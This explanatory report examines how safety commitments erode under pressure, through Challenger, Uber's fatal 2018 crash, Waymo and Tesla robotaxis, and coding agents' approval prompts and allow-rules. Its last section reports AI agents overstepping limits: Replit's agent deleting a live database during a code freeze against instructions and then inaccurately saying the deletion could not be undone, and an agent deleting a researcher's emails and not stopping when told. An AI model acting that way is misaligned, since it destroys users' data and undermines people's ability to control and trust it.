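# Keeping Design-Time Safety Commitments for Autonomous Systems Under Operational Pressure

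## What a design-time safety commitment is, and why pressure wears it down

A design-time safety commitment is a safety limit, procedure or promise that an organisation sets before a system goes into operation, to bind the people who later run it. Organisations make such commitments for many hazardous technologies, but they matter particularly for autonomous systems, which are machines and software that act for long stretches without a person directing each step. The people in charge of these systems have fewer chances to correct a mistake once the system is running. Autonomous systems include self-driving cars, some weapons and AI agents (AI systems that take many steps and use tools towards a goal with little human direction).

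The main kinds are these:

- A technical limit restricts what the system can do at all: engineers run a coding agent on a computer with no connection to the internet.
- A staffing rule fixes who must be present: two people ride in every test car.
- An operating boundary fixes where and when the system may work: a driverless taxi carries passengers only inside one mapped district, and never in fog.
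- An approval gate holds an activity back until someone signs: no new driving software goes onto public roads until a review board has accepted its safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting.
- An if-then commitment is a promise to apply stated safeguards, or to pause, if a system reaches a stated capability: a laboratory promises to stop training a model that proves able to carry out a major cyberattack by itself.

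Operational pressure is whatever makes the commitment hard to keep at the moment of decision. It may come from a deadline, a budget, a rival, a customer or a real emergency.

Suppose a company's handbook requires two people in every test vehicle, one to watch the road and one to watch the software. On Monday the second person is ill, a demonstration is due on Friday, and the shift leader sends the car out with only a driver. This is a deviation, because the company has acted against a commitment that is still formally in force. Now suppose the shift leader first asks the safety manager, who approves four days of solo driving on one named route, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. This is an exception, or waiver, because someone with authority has approved the departure in advance for a stated scope and time. The speed cap is a compensating control, a temporary safeguard against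 the risk the exception creates. A revision changes the commitment itself. The company might gather evidence that a camera trained on the driver's eyes catches inattention as reliably as a colleague does, after which its safety board votes under the handbook's amendment procedure and the next edition requires one person and a camera.

In each case, a passer-by would see a test car with one person in it. The cases differ in who decided, when and on what evidence, and in whether the old rule still applies the following week. They can be hard to tell apart. A safety manager who renews the four-day waiver every week for a year has in effect revised the rule, without anyone considering whether it should be revised.

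A deviation is still a deviation even if it ends in a safe return. In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) similarly judge an AI agent's departure from its instructions by whether it was visible, logged, within a stated scope and open to appeal by an accountable human. They reject the outcome as a criterion because nobody knows it at the time when the departure would have to be prevented. They also consider visibility insufficient, because a visible departure can still be unauthorised or harm a third party.

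### Why people commit in advance

The shift leader on Monday knows that filling the second seat will take either one more wage or a lost day of testing. The benefit is protection against an unlikely event that has never happened at the company. The people who write the rule months earlier have no demonstration due on Friday, and they can consider all the shifts it will cover.

Economists and philosophers had studied this problem before anyone built a self-driving car. Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a party can gain by destroying its own options. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, and an enemy who knows this will expect it to fight. Jon Elster applied the idea to a single person in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Ulysses orders his crew to tie him to the mast before the ship comes within earshot of the Sirens, because he expects their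 song to change what he wants.

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that the problem remains even when nobody is tempted or misinformed. A government that wants to keep houses off a flood plain announces that it won't build dams there. Once the houses are built, however, building the dams becomes the best policy, and people who foresee this build their houses anyway. This is called time inconsistency. The plan that was best at the outset is no longer best when it is time to carry it out, even though nothing unforeseen has happened.

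A safety promise can work the same way. A company gets much of the benefit when it makes the promise, in permits, recruits and customers' trust. By the time it has to keep the promise, it already has those gains and is left mostly with the burden, unless breaking the promise would also harm it. Ulysses was tied with rope, whereas most organisations rely on a document that the people it binds can often rewrite. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster grew doubtful about extending the image from individuals to societies, because people who write constitutions often mean to bind others. Staffing rules can also bind others, since engineers write them and an operations manager who had no part in writing them has to cover the cost.

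A serious argument against binding anyone early is that the rule may be wrong. Designers know least about a system when they write its rules. Technologies are easiest to control before people understand their effects, but people understand those effects only after wide use, a dilemma associated with David Collingridge that Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) restate in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, observed that people practically never follow rules and instructions to the letter. Whoever writes an instruction usually has one task in mind and cannot foresee local conditions, while the worker has several tasks running at once. Civil servants can therefore strike by following their rules exactly. Rasmussen thought that even in nuclear power stations, operators' violations looked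 quite rational given their workload and the time they had.

His evidence applies most strongly to detailed procedures that prescribe a sequence of acts. It applies less to a coarse limit, such as requiring two people in the car, which lets the crew do the work in whatever order suits them that day. The chance that a rule is wrong is a good reason to provide a way to revise it and grant exceptions, but a weaker reason to leave the decision to whoever has to meet the deadline. That person may well know the local conditions better than the designer did, but knows no more about rare accidents and has a stronger motive to discount them.

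### The arithmetic of a small risk

Suppose each run with a lone driver carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident. A shift leader who expects nothing to happen on a given run will almost certainly be right. But if the company routinely makes such runs, and they are independent, the chance of at least one serious accident in *n* runs is 1 − 0.999^*n*. The chance is about 18% over 200 runs, which takes less than a year at one run per working day, and it reaches 50% at run 693.

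Run 150 is no more dangerous than run 1, so the decision to drive alone looks equally harmless every time. The 18% risk comes from driving alone whenever a deadline is tight, a policy that nobody on the shift ever explicitly approves. Writing the rule at design time forces someone to consider that larger risk.

A short accident-free record is weak evidence of safety, though the company will also be tempted to rely on it. After fifty solo runs without an accident, the company can rule out, at 95% confidence, only accident rates above about 6% per run. At those rates, at least 95% of fifty-run series would include an accident (solving (1 − *p*)^50 = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 0.058). The record is still compatible with a car that has a serious accident once in every twenty-five runs. To exclude a rate above 1 in 1,000, the company would need 2,995 accident-free runs. Fifty accident-free runs also do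 little to distinguish a good system from a bad one, because they occur 95% of the time if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 and about 60% of the time if it is ten times higher.

Both calculations assume a constant rate. People who get away with a small deviation may try a larger one, and then the risk rises while the record keeps improving.

### Challenger, January 1986

NASA's managers relied on a record of this kind in the years before the *Challenger* accident. On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and its crew of seven died. The contractor Morton Thiokol had built the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters in segments, with rubber O-rings to seal the joints against hot gas.

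The designers had expected no erosion of the O-rings. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that when erosion appeared, NASA and Thiokol set a tolerance for it. At a review in March 1984, they estimated that the worst case was 0.090 inches, and accepted it because a ring had held in the laboratory with 0.095 inches missing. In April 1985, a ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches. NASA then imposed a launch constraint, which barred flights until everyone agreed that the problem was under control. The booster project manager, Lawrence Mulloy, waived it for six launches in a row, and the senior officials who certified the shuttle as ready did not know that the constraint existed. Together, these six exceptions amounted to a revision of the safety commitment that nobody had proposed or defended as one.

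On the evening before the launch, with a forecast of 26°F, Thiokol's engineers recommended against flying below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest launch so far. According to testimony to the Commission, George Hardy of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center said on the telephone conference that he was appalled by the recommendation. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. During that time, one of them told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company then withdrew its objection. Lund testified that "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready."

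The burden of proof normally lay with those who wanted to fly, but that evening it had shifted to those who wanted to stop, and they could not meet it. When asked to quantify his concern, the engineer Roger Boisjoly had no data to do so, and another participant pointed out that gas had also leaked past a ring on a launch at 75°F. NASA's own flight history contained better evidence. The rings had shown heat damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of twenty at 66°F or above. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had made that comparison, according to the Commission, so the outcome depended on which side had the burden of proof.

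In his appendix to the Commission's report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman compared this reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. He found that the rules for the shuttle's main engines had slackened in the same way. Engineers had set the running limit for certain turbine blades at the point where a test had revealed cracks, and had then stopped counting a crack as a failure. Estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from roughly 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. The flight record was too short to show which was right. Twenty-four flights without a loss rule out, at 95% confidence, only a loss rate above about 12%, and if the engineers' figure was right, there was still a 79% chance of twenty-four safe flights.

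The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process "normalisation of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). People repeatedly depart from a safety norm, no disaster follows, and they come to see the departure as normal. The engineers and managers she studied sincerely believed that the launch was safe, as Barkett and colleagues stress. Feynman's image suggests a knowing gamble, although he too wrote that officials had fooled themselves. The difference matters for remedies because the threat of punishment does little to deter people who do not think they are gambling.

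### How the drift works

Barkett and colleagues take four mechanisms from Vaughan's work and from later writing on organisational drift. One is production pressure, which gives people a reason to reduce how much safety work slows them down. It also gradually moves the burden of proof onto those who urge caution, though Lund's testimony describes this shift happening in a single evening.

Their second mechanism is false assurance from past success, in which people treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. They call this inference logically invalid, which is slightly too strong. Fifty runs without an accident are strong evidence against an accident rate of one in ten, but almost no evidence that the rate is as low as a hazardous system requires.

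In structural secrecy, division of labour and reporting up a hierarchy are enough to keep a warning from the people who could act on it, even if nobody hides anything. The Commission found that an 18-page briefing on the O-rings in February 1985 named low temperature as a concern, but by the time it reached the top-level review, it had shrunk to a single chart that did not mention temperature.

The last mechanism is the erosion of independent oversight, which Barkett and colleagues illustrate with the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019. Boeing employees had done much of the safety analysis that the US aviation regulator nominally supervised, and the regulator's managers had overruled their own engineers. NASA had a safety staff in 1986, but the Commission was surprised to find that nobody had thought to invite any of them to the conference on the eve of the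 launch.

This can happen without anyone skipping a procedure. NASA held its readiness reviews for *Challenger* on schedule, and the responsible managers signed the certificates. Barkett and colleagues therefore doubt that more rules alone would help, and they think AI companies could complete all their safety processes and still drift.

Rasmussen explained the direction of the drift by picturing work as a space bounded by economic failure, an intolerable workload and the limit of safe performance. Managers push away from the first boundary and staff from the second, so together they move towards the third. Nobody knows exactly where the third boundary lies (Surfing Complexity, *Transgressing the boundaries*, 2021), so people go by where they believe it is. They also see only their own part of the work. Rasmussen traced the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge to separate choices about ship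 design, cargo, passenger numbers, berths and timetables. People in different departments had each made a locally sensible saving, and none of them could see how the savings combined.

Such a process can run for years. In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, the sociologist Barry Turner (1976) compared public inquiries into three disasters and found that they shared features including rigid institutional beliefs, distracting side issues and neglect of complaints from outsiders. He called the period before an accident its incubation period. *It's time to step it up*, a paper on healthcare investigations, summarises his theory as saying that warning signs build up during this period, and people miss or ignore them because they share a belief that the organisation operates safely. Staff turnover contributes to the process. In *When Cutting Corners Becomes the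 Norm*, an article for the US Army's safety centre, Acord (2025) quotes a warning that a newcomer may not recognise a routine violation as one.

The evidence that the pattern is general is broad but thin. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) gathered 33 studies from fields including oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, rail and healthcare. It sorted their recurring themes into seven components: risk normalisation, production pressure, the design of procedures and workplaces, leadership, culture, a lack of negative consequences, and the response to early warnings. Barkett and colleagues cite the review as consistent evidence for their mechanisms in every sector examined, but its components only partly match those mechanisms. Both lists include pressure and the absence of bad outcomes. The review mentions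 structural secrecy only in passing, and independent oversight is not one of its seven components.

The reviewers also found their papers by searching for the term and its variants, so they were unlikely to come across an industry where the pattern is missing. Of the 33 studies, 21 relied on secondary data. A single person coded the texts, and Sedlar and colleagues describe their own model as untested. Their review still usefully recounts an analysis by Dillon and colleagues, which found that the number of anomaly reports fell as missions accumulated before each of the two shuttle disasters, probably because people had stopped regarding the anomalies as anomalies. Three of the reviewed papers also warn that a new safeguard can make people feel safer and so more willing to bypass an older one.

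Barkett and colleagues concede that the full record of such a process exists only after the failure it leads to. Before then, a series of loosened rules could equally well come from an organisation that is learning, although checking whether the changes followed new safety findings or a rival's move offers a partial test. They also claim that the process is invisible to those undergoing it, which the *Challenger* record does not fully support. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned his managers in writing that the joint could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order", and in October his colleague Robert Ebeling opened a report with the word "HELP!" Boisjoly felt the burden of proof shifting during the pre-launch conference, while Lund, by his own account, took several days to notice. Thiokol could have prevented the launch, since Hardy had said that he would not fly against the company's advice, but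 its engineers could not because they lacked stop authority, the recognised right of a named person or role to halt an activity without first winning the argument.

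## Removing human supervisors from self-driving cars: Uber in 2018 and the robotaxi fleets since

Developers of self-driving cars begin with a trained person in the driver's seat who can take over. They expect to remove that person eventually, because they are trying to build a taxi without a driver. Removing the person does not necessarily break a commitment, but it is hard to tell a justified removal from a careless one. Uber halved the crew of its test cars in autumn 2017, and about five months later one of the cars killed a pedestrian. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, and Tesla now carry passengers with no employee in the car.

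### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 struck Elaine Herzberg at 39 mph as she pushed a bicycle across a wide avenue in Tempe, Arizona, well away from any crosswalk. She died at the scene. An experimental driving system fitted by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was controlling the car, with a single employee behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

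| Seconds before impact | Classification of Herzberg | Prediction or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Radar detects her outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | System predicts that the object will stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Prediction switches between standing still and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, then travelling along the next lane |
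| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | System plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Steering plan no longer works; a one-second suppression of braking begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; an alarm sounds and the system starts a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | Operator turns the wheel |

The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Whenever its classification of her changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it lost the evidence that she was moving steadily across the road. Its designers had also not accounted for people who cross away from a crosswalk, though Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such people.

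The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and spent about a third of the journey looking down. She looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding. It named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision, Herzberg's decision to cross there, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors.

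Using the phone plainly broke Uber's rules, but it was also predictable. People are poor at watching a machine that seldom fails, and they get worse as the machine improves, an effect known as automation complacency. A company that relies on a human monitor therefore needs some way of keeping the monitor alert.

### The safeguards Uber had given up

When the operator began her training in 2017, Uber's protocol required two people in the car. One watched the road from the driver's seat, and the other sat beside the driver with a laptop and labelled unusual events for the engineers. That autumn Uber gave both jobs to the driver and installed a tablet that made labelling simpler. Uber told the NTSB that combining the jobs was an operational decision, which allowed it to run more cars.

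The tablet could take over the second person's labelling work, but it could not watch the road or discourage the operator at the wheel from watching television. It also gave that operator a reason to look away from the road. The NTSB's account of the change does not mention any assessment of what the second person had contributed to safety. Other developers, including General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019).

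Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever its experimental system was driving, because Volvo's radar and Uber's worked on the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brake controller had no rule for choosing between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg might have walked. Its braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British test organisation, ran a similar scenario on a closed course, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably. The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed this protection without fully replacing it.

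Uber suppressed hard braking for one second to guard against false alarms, because an experimental system that brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there can cause a crash. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, although no alarm alerted her when it began. If braking could no longer prevent a collision after that second, the system slowed the car gently instead of braking hard to reduce the force of the impact.

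The NTSB's figures allow a rough estimate of how the pause affected the impact speed. The car was travelling at 43 mph when the pause began. If it had started braking then, it would still have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph, because the system limited how quickly deceleration could build up. Deceleration could rise by only 5 m/s² each second, so the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach the system's ceiling of 7 m/s². Braking at that ceiling immediately would have reduced the impact speed to about 18 mph. Removing the pause alone would have helped little, because the designers had placed several restrictions on emergency braking and counted on the operator to make up for all of them.

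Uber had reason to doubt that she could. A camera faced each operator, and between April 2017 and February 2018 the company caught 18 of them breaking the phone rule. It dismissed nine and retrained nine. It caught these 18 even though supervisors rarely checked the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a problem. Nobody at Uber's self-driving unit had the job of putting these facts together. The unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations, who had no background in safety management, also covered that role.

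Uber's cut from two operators to one was a revision of its protocol rather than a deviation from it, because the company made the change openly and the people who made it had the authority to do so. The change was a single business decision, not the result of a long series of tolerated violations, as in the normalisation of deviance at NASA. Uber had recorded only part of the purpose of the safeguard it was changing.

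### What Uber changed before it resumed testing

Uber stopped all road testing the next day, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test in the state a week later. Uber resumed testing on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with a top speed of 25 mph instead of 45. Two people rode in each car. A new camera sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds.

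Volvo's emergency braking now stayed on. Its conflict with Uber's system had been real, but Uber resolved it by moving its own radar to another frequency and agreeing with Volvo on which system's commands would take priority. Engineers removed the one-second pause, quadrupled the limit on how fast deceleration could build, and allowed hard braking to make a crash less severe. The software now kept an object's history when its classification changed and allowed for people crossing anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, a version from September 2018 started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms, but a test at 25 mph does not show whether the pause had been unnecessary at 45 mph.

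Uber set up a safety department independent of the development and testing teams. Any employee could now report a concern and ask for testing to stop, but employees lacked stop authority because someone else still had to agree. The NTSB judged that these measures had begun to address the problem. Streetsblog (2019) reported that prosecutors brought no criminal charges against the company.

### How Waymo took the operator out

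Waymo made its first driverless trip on public roads in 2015 and began a driverless test programme in Phoenix in 2017, according to Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018). Arizona did not require developers to apply for permission, so Waymo faced no more outside review there than Uber did, but it differed from Uber in what it examined internally.

Waymo's published approval criteria date from *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). Each approval covers one software configuration for one vehicle model, one use and one operational design domain, the industry's term for an operating boundary. The review is most detailed when Waymo removes the human operator, because the operator is a safeguard. Waymo grants approval when it judges that the new conditions create no "unreasonable risks to safety". This standard has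 no numerical threshold, and Waymo's own employees apply it.

Waymo tried to measure what its operators contributed by simulating what would have happened each time if an operator had not taken over from the software. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, with 18 actual contacts, many of them minor, and 29 more that occurred only in the simulations. Waymo expected none of the 47 to cause severe injury. The 29 simulated contacts are an estimate of how many the operators prevented. Uber never made such an estimate for its second operator. Waymo's estimate depends on its own model of how other road users would have reacted. The mileage is also too small to establish the risk of death. Even 6.1 million miles without a death rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above one per two million miles, about forty times the American average.

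Waymo later organised its evidence as a safety case, which *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò et al., 2023) describes. A safety case for a driverless car starts from a claim such as "this car poses no unreasonable risk on these streets". Developers break this into narrower claims, for instance that the car detects pedestrians at night or stops safely when a sensor fails, and support each one with simulations, track tests and road data. The format lets a reviewer find the claim with the weakest support, but it does not guarantee that anyone has thought of every claim the argument needs.

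California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adds an outside check by requiring developers to test with a safety driver, then without one, before they can apply to offer a commercial service. In April 2026 the DMV approved rules that require at least 50,000 test miles in each phase for light vehicles, according to Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*. That distance provides weak statistical evidence of safety, because completing a phase without a crash would rule out only crash rates above about one per 17,000 miles. The phases are more useful as a way to give officials several chances to inspect a company's methods and refuse the next step.

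Automation complacency also gives companies an argument for removing the operator. If people monitor a reliable system poorly, the operator becomes less useful as the system improves, and eventually provides more reassurance than protection. This argument works only for a car that can handle emergencies alone, which Uber's 2018 car was, by design, unable to do.

### Waymo on the freeways

Waymo opened its service to freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025. On 18 May 2026, some of its cars drove into active construction zones in California. Waymo accepted restrictions, made corrections and recalled nearly 4,000 cars. A robotaxi recall is usually a software update under federal supervision. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101. The next day, another tried to get past police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Highway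 280.

The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways on 11 November. It called the cars an "imminent hazard" because the incursions had recurred after the earlier corrections, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions, as the Associated Press reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). It also suspended freeway driving in its other markets, which the California order did not require. On 19 November it filed two more recalls, covering closed freeway lanes and police hand signals. The recalls applied to all 4,488 of its cars, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

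Waymo's reply is accurate but weak evidence. Road workers inside a closure depend on cars staying out of it, and we can learn very little from a few incursions without a collision about how often one would kill someone. Whether incursions recur after a correction is better evidence, because it directly tests whether Waymo can recognise when it has solved a problem.

Waymo's recall in December 2025 raises the same doubt. Its cars sometimes passed school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing, and Waymo said it had updated every affected car by November. Most of the incidents that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle regulator, is now examining happened after that update, Reuters reported in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête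 sur Waymo* that schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six, and that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026. A later update could explain the lack of citations, but some violations may also have gone uncited.

Waymo's strongest argument is its crash record on city streets. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues, another Waymo team, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with local human benchmarks and found substantially fewer injury crashes. Those miles ended in January 2025, before the public freeway service opened. A good record on city streets is poor evidence of how the cars handle a coned-off freeway lane at 65 mph, and crash rates don't count cars that enter a closure without hitting anything.

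### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat. In January 2026 it began running some cars without one. In July its head of AI told investors that the fleet had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*).

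The strength of the claim depends on what counts as notable. Even if "notable" covered every crash that police would record, the claim would be modest. American drivers have roughly one such crash per half a million miles, so a group of average drivers would have about an even chance of covering 380,000 miles without one. The total also doesn't show how often the employees had stepped in before Tesla removed them, which would be a more direct measure of the risk they had been controlling.

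On 3 September 2026, Tesla began carrying passengers in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and NHTSA did not open an audit of Tesla's certification until the day of the launch. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency is examining, among other things, how far Tesla relied on deciding that certain standards did not apply. The audit mainly covers whether the vehicle meets equipment standards, not how well its software drives.

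Cybercabs had eight crashes in their first two months, as Loynds (2026) reports in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already*, citing the news site Electrek. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that four happened in driverless service at about 5 mph or less, and that the two that caused injuries happened during faster tests with a driver aboard. Human drivers often don't report bumps at walking pace, so comparing all eight crashes with police statistics would be unfair to Tesla. A crash rate also can't be calculated without the number of miles driven.

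A critic who writes as Motorhead (2026) argues in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that robotaxi crashes have risen faster than robotaxi miles. The newsletter makes the same argument about customers' cars running Tesla's driver-assistance software. But its own figures show that city driving grew from 36% to 42% of those cars' miles, which may explain at least part of the rise, since city streets are harder than highways. Outsiders have trouble settling such disputes because the federal crash records on Tesla's driver-assistance software contain redactions, as Hill and Parkinson (2026) point out in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*. Waymo's and Tesla's figures are also not comparable, because the two fleets drive in different places and at different speeds, and Tesla's driverless mileage is far smaller.

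### When a relaxation has evidence behind it

Uber had the authority to remove the second operator, but authority is not enough to justify relaxing a safeguard on evidence. The company must also identify every risk the safeguard controlled, including those outside the operator's job description, and show that something else now controls them. Uber showed that a tablet could replace the second operator's labelling work. Waymo's simulations in Phoenix addressed the harder question of what happens when nobody takes the wheel, which Tesla's mileage total does not answer.

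The evidence must also come from the conditions in which the system will operate. Waymo's approval process reflects this by tying each decision to an operating boundary, yet the company moved onto freeways with cars that could not reliably recognise a closed lane. Critics can fairly call that a failure of its safety case, but that does not mean Waymo deviated from its commitments, because it had permission to drive there. After the May incidents, however, Waymo needed evidence that its corrections worked before returning to the freeways, and the events of November showed that whatever evidence it had was inadequate.

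Finally, someone other than the fleet's operator should be able to restore the safeguard when the evidence turns out to be wrong. Arizona suspended Uber's testing only after a death. California restricted Waymo's freeway service before any collision had occurred in a freeway closure, and it left the company's service on ordinary streets alone. If driverless cars injure fewer people on city streets than human drivers do, as Waymo's data suggest, banning them there would probably lead to more injuries.

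## Coding agents at work: approval prompts, code freezes and access to live systems

A coding agent is an AI system that writes and runs software for a developer. The developer describes a task, and the agent reads and edits files, runs commands and checks the results, sometimes over hundreds of steps. Many agents stop before a risky step and ask the developer to approve it. Much like Uber's operator in Tempe, the developer then has to watch a system that seldom fails.

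When companies adopt coding agents, they usually commit to human approval and to least privilege, the security rule that a person or program gets only the access its task requires. Companies also keep live systems, which customers use, separate from the test copies on which developers try out changes. Some declare a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the live system. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, reports that by default Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could read the files in its starting folder but needed the user's approval to edit them or run a command. It could not write outside that folder.

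These rules take time to follow. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and one complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

### How approval becomes automatic

Users of Claude Code accepted 93% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and the figure later reached 97%, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests were probably for routine commands that deserved approval, so these rates don't prove carelessness. But when the agent presented a whole plan, users rejected it 39% of the time. They may have rejected plans for reasons of taste as well as safety, but they had to read a plan to reject it for either reason.

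Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a test environment. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of an ordinary permission prompt. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than developers at work.

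Developers at work have deadlines, though. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues in an interview about having three hours left to deliver something and said, "I'm not going to read anything." Of the 107 people who answered their survey questions about permissions, 20.6% approved requests by default and 33.6% had become less careful over time. Nearly half believed they read requests carefully. All were volunteers describing their own habits, so lapses may be more common than they reported.

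Even someone who reads an approval prompt carefully can miss the danger. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that a prompt may show a familiar command for building a program without showing which files the build will change. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action, for instance in earlier steps.

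*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) therefore treats human attention as a limited resource. It compares two hypothetical safeguards, one that refers five actions a day to a reviewer and one that refers five hundred. A reviewer can read five requests properly, but by the three-hundredth routine request, the reviewer is tired and used to clicking "approve", so a malicious action is likely to get through.

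People might do better if they made their decisions before the requests arrived. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who had no software background. They supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, and another relied on an automatic reviewer. A third group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

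The standing rules gave the weakest protection. They blocked about 40% of the overreaching actions, compared with about 60% for case-by-case approval and 54% for the automatic reviewer. Participants could have committed to decisions at design time, but they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to decide while the agent waited for an answer. In this group, 148 overreaching actions went ahead, and a person had explicitly approved 133 of them.

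People who had to approve each action in this study did far better than Anthropic's testers, but they saw only 18 requests, and more than a third of those were bad. A coding agent produces long runs of harmless requests, which are much harder to keep reading.

### How access widens

Developers can write an allow-rule, which lets the agent run a certain kind of command without asking for approval. By June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written one for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. Anthropic found that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules let the agent run any program written in a language such as Python, which in practice allows nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

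An allow-rule with no end date revises the original commitment, even if the developer thinks of it as an exception. Developers often write such a rule in the middle of a task to stop the interruptions, but it also covers later tasks that nobody has thought about yet. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes how such choices reduce fatigue but silently widen what the agent may do unchecked.

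Some experimental permission systems learn from a user's past approvals. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating those approvals as preferences, because the user may have clicked "allow" out of tiredness or haste. A system that learned from such approvals could turn them into a lasting policy.

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Mistakes by the AI model were a cause in 168 of the reports. Failures in the software that runs the model's commands and is supposed to stop harmful ones were a cause in 218, and many reports involved both. Among the harmful cases where the outcome was known, 40% involved data or secrets that the user could not fully recover. People rarely post about uneventful use, so the collection cannot show how often agents cause harm.

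### Replit's code freeze

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from Replit, whose software lets people build applications by describing them. The project was under a "code and action freeze", and the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. Fortune (2025), drawing on Lemkin's posts, reported that the agent nevertheless deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent then wrote that he could not roll the deletion back, but Lemkin recovered the data himself.

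The agent, rather than a hurried employee, broke the rule in this case, and it was able to because it still had access to the live database during the freeze. A language model may follow an instruction most of the time, but the instruction does not limit what the model can do. Yan recounts a similar incident in which a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting her emails anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

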